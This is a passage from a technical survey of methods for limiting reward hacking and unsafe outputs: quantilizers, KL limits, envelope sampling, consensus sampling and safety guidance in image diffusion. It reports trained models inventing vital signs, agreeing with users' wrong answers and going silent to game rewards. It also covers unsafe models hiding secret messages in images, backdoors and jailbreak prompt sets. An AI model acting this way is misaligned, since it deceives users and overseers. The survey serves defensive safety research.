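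The limit compounds over repeated choices, and MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. With q = 0.1, a quantilizer that ranks whole answers can make a harmful ten-token text at most 10 times as likely. If it ranks the possible tokens at each step, the same text can become up to 10 billion times as likely.

In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) divides an action's true value into the reward the designer specified and an unstated remainder. If the remainder is never positive and averages at least −k over human demonstrations, it lowers a quantilizer's average true value by at most k/q. If the remainder can be arbitrarily good or bad, there is no such guarantee, because large benefits might offset large harms in the demonstrations and the quantilizer might keep only the harms.

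In Carey's experiments, agents played three simple games with misleading rewards. For example, a simulated robot that was supposed to hop forwards was rewarded for leaning forwards. Quantilizers, trained to imitate the highest-scoring human demonstrations, did better in all three games than agents trained to maximise the reward. But a quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation of all the demonstrations only in the hopping game. Quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including a pinball game that was the only one of the three to meet the theorem's conditions. The quantilizers were approximations learned from a limited number of demonstrations, so the exact guarantee did not apply to them.

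### Rewards with heavy-tailed errors

The limit of e^(1/β) applies only if rewards are bounded. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) consider unbounded rewards, which they write as true utility plus an error. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Their conclusions depend on whether the error is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the chance of an error above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t.

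If the reference model's rewards are heavy-tailed, there are provably policies with an average reward as high as one likes and a KL divergence from the reference as small as one likes. The proof raises the chance of a reward above a threshold t to c/t, which adds roughly c or more to the average. For example, if the reference model exceeds t with probability 1/t² and c = 10, then at t = 1,000 the new policy exceeds it 1% of the time instead of once in a million, and the KL divergence is about 0.08 nats. At t = 1 million, the divergence is only about 0.00015 nats. If the reference model's chance of exceeding t instead shrinks exponentially, as e^(−t), the divergence stays near 10 nats however high the threshold is.

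Such a policy barely differs from the reference model, so if true utility is light-tailed, its true utility is hardly any higher. "Catastrophic" refers to this lack of improvement. The policy very rarely produces the outputs with huge errors, so the theorem does not show that the policy does more harm than the reference model.

The theorem also does not imply that training would find such a policy. With a heavy-tailed reward, the tilt's normaliser is infinite at every β, so there is no single best policy and the result depends on how training proceeds. Kwa and colleagues think the reward and the KL divergence would more likely both keep growing, in which case utility might grow too. They prove that the optimal policy's utility grows without limit as the penalty weakens if error and utility are independent and both light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit. They acknowledge that error and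 utility are probably not independent in practice.

Heavy-tailed reward errors also affect quantilizers. Kwa and colleagues analyse a policy that, like a quantilizer, keeps only outputs with a measured reward above a threshold. If the error is independent of utility and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average utility of the kept outputs falls back to the reference model's average as the threshold rises. A very strict quantilizer would then keep mostly outputs with large errors, with no gain in average utility.

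Tests on two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, found little sign of heavy tails. The larger model's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model roughly followed a bell curve, although its scores for random tokens were ambiguous. A search for high-scoring texts found one with a reward of 2.24, against an average of 0.33. That text was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of about 13 nats and add only about 0.02 to the average reward. Light-tailed rewards suggest that the errors are light-tailed too, but do not prove it.

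Restricting rewards to a range such as 0 to 1 rules out this failure, but not the more ordinary one in which a rare harmful answer wrongly gets a reward of 1 and a weak penalty lets training make it common.

### Correcting the reward or the weights

A developer can also look for a reward model's mistakes before training exploits them. The difficulty is that a reward model may rate typical answers correctly and overrate only a few that the reference model almost never gives. Expert labels on ordinary samples would then probably miss the problem. *Envelope sampling*, introduced by Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, chooses which answers the experts should label instead:

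1. Consider every reward that is within a chosen distance of the current reward model.
2. For each output, find the highest probability that it has under any of the corresponding tilts.
3. Rescale these probabilities so that they sum to one, and draw the outputs to label from the result.

This is the maximum rule from the family of generalised means, applied to a set of possible future policies. It minimises the largest density ratio between any of those policies and the distribution of labelled outputs. The paper proves that the final policy's shortfall from the optimum is at most this ratio times the variance of the remaining reward error over the labelled distribution, divided by 2β. The result assumes that the true reward and the corrected one are both close to the current reward model, and a developer usually can't verify that assumption.

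Dandapanthula and colleagues tested the method on a 4-billion-parameter model that writes clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. The reward came from a second model that scored completeness. It favoured notes with vital signs, such as blood pressure, even when the writer had invented them. The researchers used eight labelled notes to revise the scoring instructions, then trained the writer:

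| Writer | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Trained after labelling ordinary samples | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Trained after labelling envelope samples | 1.0% | 0.658 |

The labels and quality scores came from a stronger language model, not from physicians, so the experiment shows agreement with that model's judgement.

In a second test, a 27-billion-parameter model answered trivia questions after a user had suggested a wrong answer. It gave the wrong answer 3.1% of the time, and tilting it towards a judge that rewards agreement with the user raised this to 37.7%. The error rate stayed above 33% after 256 labels on ordinary samples, 97% of which were correct answers, but fell to 2.1% after the same number of labels on envelope samples, half of which were wrong answers.

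In *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026) leave the reward unchanged and learn how much to rely on it. SLOP stands for "sharpened logarithmic opinion pool", a product whose weights can take any value, including negative ones. The method generates candidate answers to a small set of questions with known solutions, then adjusts the weights until the product favours correct candidates.

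One experiment combined an image-and-text model with an artificial reward whose accuracy the researchers could vary, and used 200 multiple-choice science questions to set the weights. The model alone was right 63% of the time, or 66% if it always gave its most likely answer. As the reward became less accurate, its learned weight shrank, so the combined accuracy fell only towards the model's own. When the reward was right less than 40% of the time, about the rate for random guessing, its weight became negative and the combined accuracy rose again, because an answer the reward favoured was now probably wrong.

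Another experiment combined four small language models on school maths problems. One model generated up to 200 candidates, and the weighted product of all four selected the best. Depending on which model generated the candidates, average accuracy rose from 44% to 63% (56% with equal weights), from 44% to 66% (56%), from 64% to 77% (72%) or from 82% to 84% (84%). Calibration therefore helped most when a weaker model generated the candidates and the stronger ones could help choose among them.

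None of these tests measured safety, and 200 calibration questions are unlikely to reveal an error that occurs once in 10,000 answers. However, the sampling procedure in the maths experiment selected one of n candidates from a single model, so it could not make any output more than n times as likely as that model did, whatever the weights.

### When the reference model only imitates people

Limiting how far a trained policy can move from a reference policy helps only if the reference is the policy developers trust. Reward training for language models usually starts from a model that predicts human text, but developers trust the behaviour of the people who wrote the text. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that staying close to an imitator does not guarantee staying close to the people it imitates.

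Suppose people never take a certain action, the imitator takes it 1% of the time but otherwise matches people, and the new policy copies the imitator exactly. KL(people‖imitator) is about 0.01 and KL(new‖imitator) is zero, yet KL(new‖people) is infinite. Training an imitator to predict people keeps KL(people‖imitator) small, which heavily penalises leaving out actions people take but only lightly penalises adding actions they never take.

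An ideal Bayesian imitator has a reason to add such behaviour. It is an average of many possible models of people, each weighted by its simplicity and by how well it predicts the data. Cohen and colleagues include every model that a computer program can express, and halve its starting weight for each additional bit of program length. Their main theorem then follows in four steps:

1. Take any program that models people, and choose a simple event that has not happened in the training data.
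2. Change the program so that it behaves identically until the event happens, and afterwards pursues the reward almost as effectively as possible.
3. If the change adds Δ bits, the new program starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the old one. The data can't lower that ratio, because both programs predict the data equally well.
4. When the event happens, programs that pursue the reward therefore hold at least about 2^(−Δ) of the imitator's weight. A policy can switch to their behaviour for a single KL cost of about 0.7Δ nats.

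An average keeps some weight on each of its members, so here the penalty for moving to a bad policy is small, and it doesn't grow with how long that policy then runs. More training data helps only by raising the complexity of the simplest event that hasn't happened yet, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows extremely slowly.

No existing language model is an ideal Bayesian imitator, so the experiment tested a weaker version of the claim. Mixtral-8x7B, trained only to predict text, played a student, and an agent trained with rewards played the teacher. The agent received a higher reward when the student's replies were more positive in tone. An empty reply counted as neutral and gave a reward of 0.5. The agent could diverge from Mixtral by at most 10 or 20 nats over a whole conversation.

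With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. It used most of the budget on the first few silences, after which Mixtral assigned high probability to further silence, so staying silent added little KL divergence. With 10 nats, the agent stayed silent only some of the time. In pairwise comparisons of transcripts, GPT-3.5 Turbo rated the original model's teaching better 89% of the time against the 20-nat agent and 85% of the time against the 10-nat agent. In longer conversations with the same total budget, silence was at least as frequent, so a small KL divergence per token did not prevent this behavior.

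A policy can make a pattern that occurs in about one conversation in 22,000 its normal behaviour by moving 10 nats from its base model. Cohen and colleagues doubt that teachers in real conversations ignore their students even that often, so the agent was probably more than 10 nats from human behaviour while staying within 10 nats of Mixtral. The experiment supports the claim that reward training can produce simple behaviour that people would not show, with only a small divergence from the base model. It does not test the theorem's further claim that policies with nearly the highest possible reward are simple.

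As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator, which keeps every model of people that remains plausible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those models assigns it. These probabilities usually add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks a person for help. As long as the true model is among the plausible ones, no action is more likely under the imitator than under real people, so a KL limit relative to the imitator is at least as strict as one relative to people. They cite a proof that requests for help become rare over time, but computing the imitator exactly is infeasible, and they leave open how to approximate it.

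### Consensus sampling

Taking low probabilities and sometimes declining to answer also works with several existing models. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, consider k models, at least s of which are safe, although nobody knows which. They focus mainly on harm that can be impossible to detect in the output, such as a secret message encoded in an ordinary-looking image.

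One option is to give each output the median of its k probabilities and then rescale. If most of the models are safe, a minority of bad ones can't push the median outside the range of the safe models' probabilities. The resulting risk is at most the sum of the safe models' risks divided by their overlap, measured here by adding up the lowest probability that any safe model gives each output. Kalai and colleagues know of no efficient way to sample from the median, so they propose *consensus sampling*:

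1. Pick one of the k models at random and have it generate an output y.
2. Calculate the probability that each of the k models gives to y.
3. Accept y with probability equal to the mean of the s smallest of these numbers divided by the mean of all k.
4. If y is rejected, return to step 1. After R rejections, abstain.

The method works on whole outputs and requires only sampling from the models and calculating the probability each gives an output. An output is unlikely to be accepted if one model gives it a high probability but the others give it a very low one.

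The proof that this limits risk is short. Let m(y) be the mean of the s smallest probabilities for y. A round proposes y with a probability equal to the mean of all k, then accepts it with probability m(y) divided by that mean, so it returns y with probability exactly m(y). For any group of s models, m(y) is no larger than the group's own mean probability for y, because m(y) uses the s smallest values. Choosing the safest s models as the group and adding up over the harmful outputs H gives

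P(a round returns a harmful output) = Σ_{y in H} m(y) ≤ mean risk of the safest s models

There are at most R rounds, so the total risk is at most R times that mean.

The proof assumes nothing about the other models. Suppose that two models each have a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer, and a third always gives the same harmful answer. An equally weighted average is harmful about a third of the time. A product is harmful every time, because the third model gives every other answer zero probability. Consensus sampling with s = 2 and R = 10 gives a harmful answer with probability at most 1 in 100,000.

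For the base and cautious models of the running example, consensus sampling with s = 1 and R = 3 gives a helpful answer 78% of the time, a refusal 16%, no answer 6% and a harmful answer 0.16%. The cautious model alone refuses half the time and is harmful 0.1% of the time. Consensus sampling can't help when the models agree only on a harmful answer. With the two policies whose product raised harm from 20% to 78%, one round returns the harmful answer 20% of the time and five rounds return it 67%, because retrying has much the same effect as the product's rescaling.

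Let A be the sum of m(y) over all outputs. Each round returns an answer with probability A, so the method abstains after R rounds with probability (1 − A)^R. Kalai and colleagues prove that no rule that always answers can guarantee a factor below 1/A for every possible set of harmful outputs. When the models overlap little, A is small, so a developer must accept either frequent abstention or a weak guarantee.

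The same proof shows that an adversary who controls the unsafe models can secretly convey at most log₂(R + 1) bits per answer, or two bits at R = 3, although repeated requests can leak more. The method also suits backdoors, which make a model misbehave when it sees a hidden trigger, because an attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in more than k − s models. Jailbreaks are harder to stop because some prompts work on many models.

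Kalai and colleagues tested the method on images from Janus-Pro-7B, an open image model. Two sources generated ordinary images, and a third hid a 20-digit card number in each image. The third source's images looked ordinary, but a decoder could recover the number from all 150 of them. An average of the three sources would return such an image a third of the time. Over 30 prompts, consensus sampling with s = 2 never returned one. It abstained on 37% of prompts at R = 1, 23% at R = 2, 10% at R = 3 and none at R = 4.

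With only 30 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for the unsafe rate extends to 12%. The test was also unusually easy, because both ordinary sources were the same model and so overlapped completely, and the third source gave probability one to its own image. Kalai and colleagues describe the test as a sanity check. In a second experiment, on strings of 64 random bits, longer hidden messages were easier to suppress because the safe sources were less likely to produce them by chance.

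### Small overlap and the cost of always answering

Independently trained language models may overlap very little on long answers. Suppose the equally weighted product of two models has a normaliser of 0.99 at every token. For whole answers of 500 tokens, the normaliser is then 0.99^500, or about 0.007, and A can't be larger than this when k = 2 and s = 1. Even 100 rounds would then end in abstention about half the time or more, and would raise the limit on risk to 100 times the safer model's risk.

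The method grew out of work on copyright, where the same problem had already appeared. Kalai and colleagues credit a 2023 algorithm by Nikhil Vyas, Sham Kakade and Boaz Barak, which trains models on separate parts of a dataset and samples only where they agree. If a copyrighted work appears in only one part, at least one model has never seen it and is very unlikely to reproduce it by chance. The algorithm corresponds to consensus sampling with s = 1. In experiments by Vyas and colleagues, models had little overlap even when trained in the same way.

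Overlap might fall more slowly than the calculation above suggests, because a good model tends to continue in the style an answer has already adopted. Overlap is also larger for short or tightly constrained outputs, such as yes/no decisions and chemical formulas. For longer answers, Kalai and colleagues suggest having one small, trusted model write every answer, with larger models supplying only short hints. Another option is to multiply the acceptance probability by a constant and cap the result at one, but this multiplies the limit on risk by the same constant.

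*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes reliable consensus sampling, a version that never abstains. After R rejections, it shortlists the rejected outputs that came closest to acceptance. For each shortlisted output, it adds up the k − s highest probabilities given by the models, then returns the output with the largest total. That total can be large even if only unsafe models favour the output.

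The paper reports that 83% of the new method's outcomes came from safe models, compared with 20% for the original, in simulations where most models were safe. But the original abstained 72% of the time, and those abstentions count against it in this comparison. Unsafe models supplied about 17% of the new method's outcomes and 8% of the original's. When the unsafe models colluded, these figures rose to 32% and 16%. The measure records which model an answer came from, not whether the answer was harmful.

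The new method's risk is at most R times the safe models' mean risk, plus (1 − A)^R times the risk of the fallback answer. The paper treats the second term as negligible because it shrinks exponentially as R grows. But with A = 0.007 and R = 100, (1 − A)^R is still about 0.5, so about half the answers would come from the fallback. The paper proves no useful limit on the fallback's risk.

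## Guidance experiments in image generation

Nearly every text-to-image model generates images by multiplying distributions through classifier-free guidance, which Jonathan Ho and Tim Salimans introduced in 2021. The guidance weight is usually well above 1, so the product is an extrapolation. Experiments on images therefore show how strong extrapolation affects fidelity and variety. They also test a common safety measure that extrapolates away from unsafe content.

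### Diffusion and scores

A diffusion model generates images by removing noise. During training, developers gradually add random noise to real images until only noise is left, and a neural network learns to estimate the *score* at every noise level. The score is the gradient of the noisy image's log-probability, which measures how quickly the log-probability rises as each pixel's value increases. To make a new image, a sampler starts from pure noise and takes small steps along the score while the noise level falls to zero.

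Of the two standard samplers, DDPM adds fresh noise at every step and DDIM adds none, so DDIM's starting noise determines the image. With exact scores and very small steps, both draw from the same distribution.

Using only the score for the prompt tends to give incoherent images that don't match the prompt well, for reasons that remain unclear, as Bradley and Nakkiran note in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector* (2024). Guidance replaces that score with

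γ × (score with the prompt) + (1 − γ) × (score without the prompt)

At any one noise level, the guided score is exactly the score of the product p(x|c)^γ × p(x)^(1−γ). The normaliser is the same for every image, so it drops out of the gradient and need not be calculated. Despite this match, Bradley and Nakkiran prove that guidance does not, in general, sample from the product. Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues (2026) still describe it as doing so in *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model*.

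### Why guidance misses the product

Their proof uses a case that can be solved exactly, in which each "image" is a single number. This number follows a bell curve centred at 0, with variance 2 without the condition and 1 with it. The product is also a bell curve, with variance 2/(γ + 1), whereas guidance gives a variance of (2 − 2^(2−2γ))/(2γ − 1) with DDPM and 2^(1−γ) with DDIM.

| Guidance weight γ | Variance of the intended product | Variance with DDPM | Variance with DDIM |
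|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| 7.5 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.01 |

Both samplers produce less varied samples than the product distribution would, and at γ = 7.5 the DDIM variance is about a twentieth of that distribution's variance.

The cause is that the result depends on whether noise is added before or after multiplying. With γ = 3 and added noise of variance 1, noising the product gives a variance of 0.5 + 1 = 1.5. Noising the two original distributions first gives variances of 3 and 2, and their product has a variance of 1.2. A correct sampler needs the score of the noised product, but guidance supplies the score of the product of the noised distributions, which is narrower. Averaging avoids this problem because noising an average gives the average of the noised distributions.

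In a second example, the unconditional distribution has two well-separated clusters and the condition selects one of them. The product is almost identical to the selected cluster, so guidance should change very little. In simulations, however, both samplers shifted the cluster's centre, and DDIM also made the cluster lopsided.

Jiang and Ma (2026), in *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design*, derive what the deterministic sampler produces in general. Up to rescaling, it is

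p(x|c)^γ × p(x)^(1−γ) × exp(−½ γ(γ − 1) D(x))

where D(x) adds up the squared difference between the two scores along the path that leads to x, weighted by the rate at which noise changes. For γ above 1, images whose paths cross regions of disagreement become less likely than the product would make them. When γ is between 0 and 1, the sign of the exponent flips and such images become too likely. Token-by-token multiplication in language models errs in the same two directions.

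Jiang and Ma checked the formula on ten points spaced around a circle, with a condition that doubles the probability of four neighbouring points. The exact product keeps those four equally likely at every γ, so any loss of variety among them comes entirely from the sampler's departure from the product. Under guidance, the least likely of the four was 67% as likely as the most likely at γ = 3, and 10% as likely at γ = 9, where the two outer points had almost vanished. The observed frequencies were within about 2% of the formula's predictions.

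Bradley and Nakkiran also show that, in the limit of small steps, DDPM with guidance is equivalent to alternating between a *predictor* and a *corrector*. The predictor takes an unguided DDIM step towards the ordinary distribution for the prompt. The corrector then takes one step of *Langevin dynamics*, which moves along a score and adds noise. Repeating this step at a fixed noise level would eventually sample from the distribution with that score, which here is a product with weight 2γ − 1 rather than γ.

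At γ = 3, the corrector therefore targets a weight of 5. In the solved example, the product with that weight has a variance of 0.33, but guidance ends at 0.39 because it takes only one corrective step at each noise level. When Bradley and Nakkiran ran the two moves explicitly on Stable Diffusion XL, an open text-to-image model, the pictures looked similar to those from ordinary guidance. The theorem also suggests that a product can be sampled more accurately by setting the corrector to the intended weight and running it for longer. Dai and Du recommend Langevin corrections for the same reason. The theorem does not explain why a sharper distribution gives better-looking pictures.

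### Fidelity, variety and oversaturation

Jiang and Ma measured how guidance affects three versions of Stable Diffusion. The table gives their results for version 1.5 with a constant guidance weight, on 1,000 captions of real photographs. Prompt match is the CLIP score, which compares an image with its caption. FID measures how far the generated images as a group are from real ones, so lower is better. Variety is the Vendi score, roughly the effective number of different images among 16 made from one prompt. Real photographs score 30.57 for prompt match and 0.33 for colour saturation.

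| γ | Prompt match | FID | Variety | Saturation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30.15 | 74.4 | 6.54 | 0.21 |
| 7 | 31.29 | 67.7 | 5.40 | 0.26 |
| 11 | 31.38 | 68.7 | 5.18 | 0.32 |
| 15 | 31.29 | 71.6 | 5.27 | 0.38 |
| 23 | 30.64 | 82.3 | 5.67 | 0.47 |

Moderate guidance makes images more realistic and closer to the prompt, but less varied. Beyond a weight of about 11, every measure of quality gets worse and colours become more saturated than in real photographs. The variety score rises again at the highest weights, but Jiang and Ma attribute this to distorted colours and broken shapes, which the score counts as variety. The sampler took only eight steps per image, and more steps might lessen the effects at extreme weights. *Initialization is Half the Battle*, a 2026 paper on choosing the starting noise, also reports that variety on Stable Diffusion 1.4 fell as the weight rose from 3.5 to 7.5.

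Oversaturation seems to come from the broad features of an image. *Guidance in the Frequency Domain Enables High-Fidelity Sampling at Low CFG Scales* (2025) separates the guidance signal into low frequencies (overall layout and large areas of colour) and high frequencies (fine detail). Too much low-frequency guidance caused oversaturation and loss of variety, while fine detail usually benefited from more guidance. *Rethinking Oversaturation in Classifier-Free Guidance via Low Frequency* (Song and Lai, 2025) also traces oversaturation and unrealistic artefacts to low-frequency signals, which accumulate redundant information from step to step. Both papers reduce oversaturation by weakening guidance at low frequencies.

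The timing of guidance also matters, because the early, noisy steps settle the layout and main colours, while the late steps fill in detail. *Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models* (2025) finds that strong early guidance reduces variety in the overall composition, while strong late guidance makes details alike. In one example with guidance concentrated late, pictures of a futuristic city had nearly identical flying cars. The paper recommends weak guidance in the early and late steps and strong guidance in the middle.

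Jiang and Ma derive a similar schedule from their formula. In a standard noise schedule, noise changes about 200 times faster at the noisy end than at the clean end, so a constant guidance weight has most of its effect on the earliest steps. Their schedule shifts guidance to the middle steps but keeps the total the same. At an average weight of 7, it raised variety from 5.40 to 5.71 with almost no change in FID. At 23, it lowered FID from 82.3 to 74.5 and saturation from 0.47 to 0.33, the level of real photographs.

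They also tested *interval guidance*, which applies guidance only in the middle 60% of the noise schedule. At an average weight of 7, it gave more variety (5.95) than either alternative but a worse FID (70.8). At 15, its FID was 86.6, against 71.6 for constant guidance. This comparison puts interval guidance at a disadvantage, because matching the total meant raising the weight inside the interval to about 24. A developer who just switches guidance off outside the interval would use less guidance overall.

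### Guidance in discrete diffusion

Some diffusion models work on tokens instead of continuous pixel values. They start from a sequence of blanks or random tokens and refine all positions over many steps. At each step the network predicts a distribution over clean tokens, and guidance combines the logits predicted with and without the condition.

*Online Class Posteriors for Interpretable and Controllable Discrete Diffusion* (Koulischer, Van De Velde and colleagues, 2026) points out that image guidance multiplies the distributions of noisy images, whereas discrete guidance multiplies the predicted distributions of clean outputs. For whole outputs, multiplying the predictions is correct at every noise level, because both predictions share the noisy sequence as evidence and the externally Bayesian property therefore applies. An ordinary image model can't multiply predictions in this way because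 it estimates a score, not a full distribution over clean images.

In practice, discrete models predict each token separately, so several tokens chosen in one step may not fit together. Kuleshov and colleagues note that normalising the guided distribution is easy for one token but needs additional methods for a sequence. *What Exactly Does Guidance Do in Masked Discrete Diffusion Models* (He, Rojas and Tao, 2025) solves the case of a perfect model exactly. In this case, guidance amplifies outputs specific to the chosen class and suppresses those shared with other classes, and the details differ between one and two dimensions. *Improving Classifier-Free Guidance in Masked Diffusion* (2025) identifies flaws in existing implementations and corrects them by rescaling the rates at which tokens change.

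### Combining conditions with "and" and "or"

Guidance can also combine several conditions. To generate an image that satisfies conditions A and B, the sampler starts from the unconditional score and adds the change that each condition makes to it. This corresponds to the product p(x) × [p(x|A)/p(x)] × [p(x|B)/p(x)]. Dai and Du show that this product is the right target if A and B are independent once the image is known. They also point out that, with five attributes that can each take ten values, a model must learn only 50 conditions instead of 100,000 combinations.

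*The Superposition of Diffusion Models Using the Itô Density Estimator* (2024) uses another meaning of "and", generating images that are equally likely under two models. These images are not necessarily very likely under either model.

A picture that satisfies A or B should come from an average of the two distributions. The score of an average is

[w₁p₁(x) × score₁ + w₂p₂(x) × score₂] / [w₁p₁(x) + w₂p₂(x)]

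so each score counts in proportion to how likely it is that the current noisy image came from that distribution. This is the same Bayesian update that lets a language model sample from an average one token at a time. It is exact at every noise level because noising and averaging commute. Fixed weights of one half would instead give the score of an equally weighted product, which favours images between the two.

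Alesiani, Warrell and colleagues (2026), in *Logical Guidance for the Exact Composition of Diffusion Models*, tested these rules on coloured digits and on simple three-dimensional scenes. A classifier checked whether each generated image met the request:

| Request | Coloured digits, fixed weights | Coloured digits, updated weights | 3D scenes, fixed weights | 3D scenes, updated weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
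| A and B | 80.4% | 80.4% | 82.4% | 82.4% |
| A or B, mutually exclusive | 77.0% | 98.0% | 63.3% | 94.3% |
| A or B, independent | 76.7% | 97.2% | 74.4% | 96.0% |

The two methods use the same rule for "and". For "or", fixed weights sometimes produced images that met both conditions or blended them, so a request for red or yellow could give orange. Raising the guidance weight from 1 to 2.5 made the fixed-weight images less varied, while the updated weights preserved variety. On photographs of faces, the difference for "or" was smaller, at 93% against 97%, and the fixed weights had a slightly better FID. The updated weights depend on good estimates of the current probabilities. A developer who only needs to sample from the average can avoid that problem by choosing A or B at random before generation.

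Combining models trained on the same data helps less. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) averaged the scores of several independently trained models, which is roughly a geometric mixture of their distributions. The combined score was more accurate, but the images were not consistently better, and on faces the ensemble did not beat its best member. Picking one model at random for each image helped slightly when the models had complementary strengths.

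### Steering away from unsafe images

The usual way to use guidance for safety is a *negative prompt*, a description of what the image should not contain. The sampler takes the score for the user's prompt and subtracts λ times the change that the negative prompt makes to the unconditional score. If this sampled exactly what it appears to, an image's probability would be proportional to

p(x|prompt) / p(unsafe|x)^λ

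This formula shows why a fixed λ can distort harmless images. Suppose a beach photograph has a 1% chance of counting as unsafe and a mountain landscape has a 0.01% chance. At λ = 1, the beach photograph becomes 100 times less likely relative to the landscape, although both are almost certainly harmless.

Koulischer and colleagues derive an alternative by subtracting the unsafe distribution instead of dividing by it, which gives a result proportional to p(x) × [1 − p(unsafe|x)]. This is an extrapolated average, but it can't become negative because the unsafe images are part of the original distribution. It lowers the odds of the beach photograph by only 1% and removes any image that is certain to be unsafe. The sampler still subtracts the same direction, but with a weight of p(unsafe|x)/[1 − p(unsafe|x)], which is about 0.01 when the estimated risk is 1% and 9 when it is 90%.

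In tests on handwritten digits, the changing weight avoided an unwanted digit with less damage to image quality than a fixed weight did. A fixed weight was also hard to choose in a test on antibody sequences. A weight strong enough to cut a common gene family from 27.8% to 1.3% of outputs badly distorted the results when used to remove a rare family. A weight suited to the rare family still left the common one in 18.6% of outputs. The changing weight reduced the common family to 1.0% and the rare one from 3.2% to 1.6%, with little distortion in either case.

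Alesiani and colleagues found a similar loss of image quality on photographs of faces. When they asked for images without an attribute, fixed-weight negation worsened FID from 21.6 to 32.9, while a changing weight worsened it only to 23.6. On the coloured digits, however, the fixed weight avoided the unwanted attribute in 99.5% of images, compared with 96.5% for the changing weight.

Safe Latent Diffusion (Schramowski et al., 2023) was an early method for steering an image model away from a text description of unsafe content. Several later methods try to intervene only where needed. *SP-Guard* (2025) estimates how unsafe a prompt is, scales the guidance accordingly, and limits it to the relevant parts of the image. *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) predicts the final image at each step and adjusts the numerical representation of the prompt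 to make that prediction safer. *Modular Energy Steering for Safe Text-to-Image Generation with Foundation Models* (2026) uses general pretrained models to judge the predicted image and steer it away from unwanted content.

Choi, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Removal Guidance*, add a method that estimates how strongly an unwanted concept is present. The estimate is

KL(prompt‖no prompt) − KL(prompt‖negative prompt)

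where each term stands for the distribution of images under that condition. It is high when the user's prompt has a strong effect on the image and that effect resembles the negative prompt's. Below a chosen threshold, the method leaves the score alone. Above it, the method calculates the smallest change that would bring the estimate back to the threshold, then multiplies that change by a constant to make removal more reliable.

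Choi and colleagues compared methods for preventing nudity in Stable Diffusion 1.4, using four collections of prompts that other researchers had designed to get past safeguards. One collection, Ring-A-Bell, came in three versions, so its results appear as a range. A detector decided which images were unsafe. They also generated images for 1,000 harmless captions. In this table, FID measures the distance from the unmodified model's images, so a lower number means less disturbance:

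| Method | Unsafe, Ring-A-Bell prompts | Unsafe, P4D prompts | Unsafe, UnlearnAtk prompts | Unsafe, MMA-Diffusion prompts | Harmless prompt match | Harmless FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90–93% | 85% | 66% | 95% | 31.10 | – |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, medium | 93–96% | 91% | 68% | 95% | 30.83 | 57.1 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, maximum | 69–80% | 79% | 51% | 89% | 29.31 | 62.6 |
| Fixed negative prompt | 17–21% | 34% | 18% | 45% | 30.49 | 51.7 |
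| Dynamic negative guidance | 20–22% | 23% | 18% | 14% | 30.79 | 56.0 |
| Safe Text embedding Guidance | 27–33% | 33% | 32% | 58% | 29.53 | 65.4 |
| Concept Removal Guidance | 1–2% | 3% | 6% | 16% | 30.85 | 36.1 |

Safe Latent Diffusion gave little protection here, even at its maximum setting, which also made images match harmless prompts less closely. These figures come from a competing team's tests on hostile prompts, so they don't show how the method performs on ordinary requests. The fixed negative prompt was much more effective but still let through between a sixth and almost half of the attacks. Concept Removal Guidance did best on three of the four collections and changed harmless images least. FID tends to be high for samples as small as 1,000, so the ranking is more informative than the exact values.

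Dynamic negative guidance, an earlier method from Koulischer's group, uses the changing weight described above. Choi and colleagues argue that it suits a fixed list of classes better than open-ended text prompts. "Not nudity" isn't a single class of images, so the probability is hard to estimate, and when the estimate is close to 1, a small error changes the weight a lot. In practice, developers cap the estimate. Koulischer and colleagues acknowledge another weakness in the version for discrete models. A token that commits the output to the unwanted class affects the estimate only after it has appeared, so the correction can come too late.

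Results were similar on two newer models. On the P4D prompts, a fixed negative prompt reduced unsafe images from 75% to 21% on Stable Diffusion XL and from 68% to 14% on Stable Diffusion 3. Concept Removal Guidance reduced them to 6% on both.

Violence was harder to remove. On three sets of hostile prompts, Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced violent images at least 96% of the time. The rate fell to 63–76% with a fixed negative prompt and to 25–30% with Concept Removal Guidance. The negative prompt had five words, including "blood" and "weapon". Choi and colleagues note that an unwanted concept can be hard to describe well.

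They also tried to remove Vincent van Gogh's style while preserving four other artists' styles. Thirty participants identified his style in 84% of the original model's images, 38% of those made with a fixed negative prompt, 30% with dynamic negative guidance and 26% with Concept Removal Guidance. The measured damage to the other styles depended partly on the judge. These participants recognised the other artists in about 80% of the original images, and only dynamic negative guidance clearly lowered that figure, to 72%. When GPT-4o judged the images, all three methods appeared to damage the other styles, with recognition falling from 90% to between 70% and 78%.

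## Guidance and contrast in language models

To prepare an image model for guidance, developers leave out the prompt for some of the training images so that the model also learns to work without one. Language models can skip this step because they can continue any text, with or without an instruction before it. Guidance for text runs the same model twice for each token, with and without the instruction, and extrapolates the difference between the log-probabilities. This token-by-token method only approximates guidance over whole answers.

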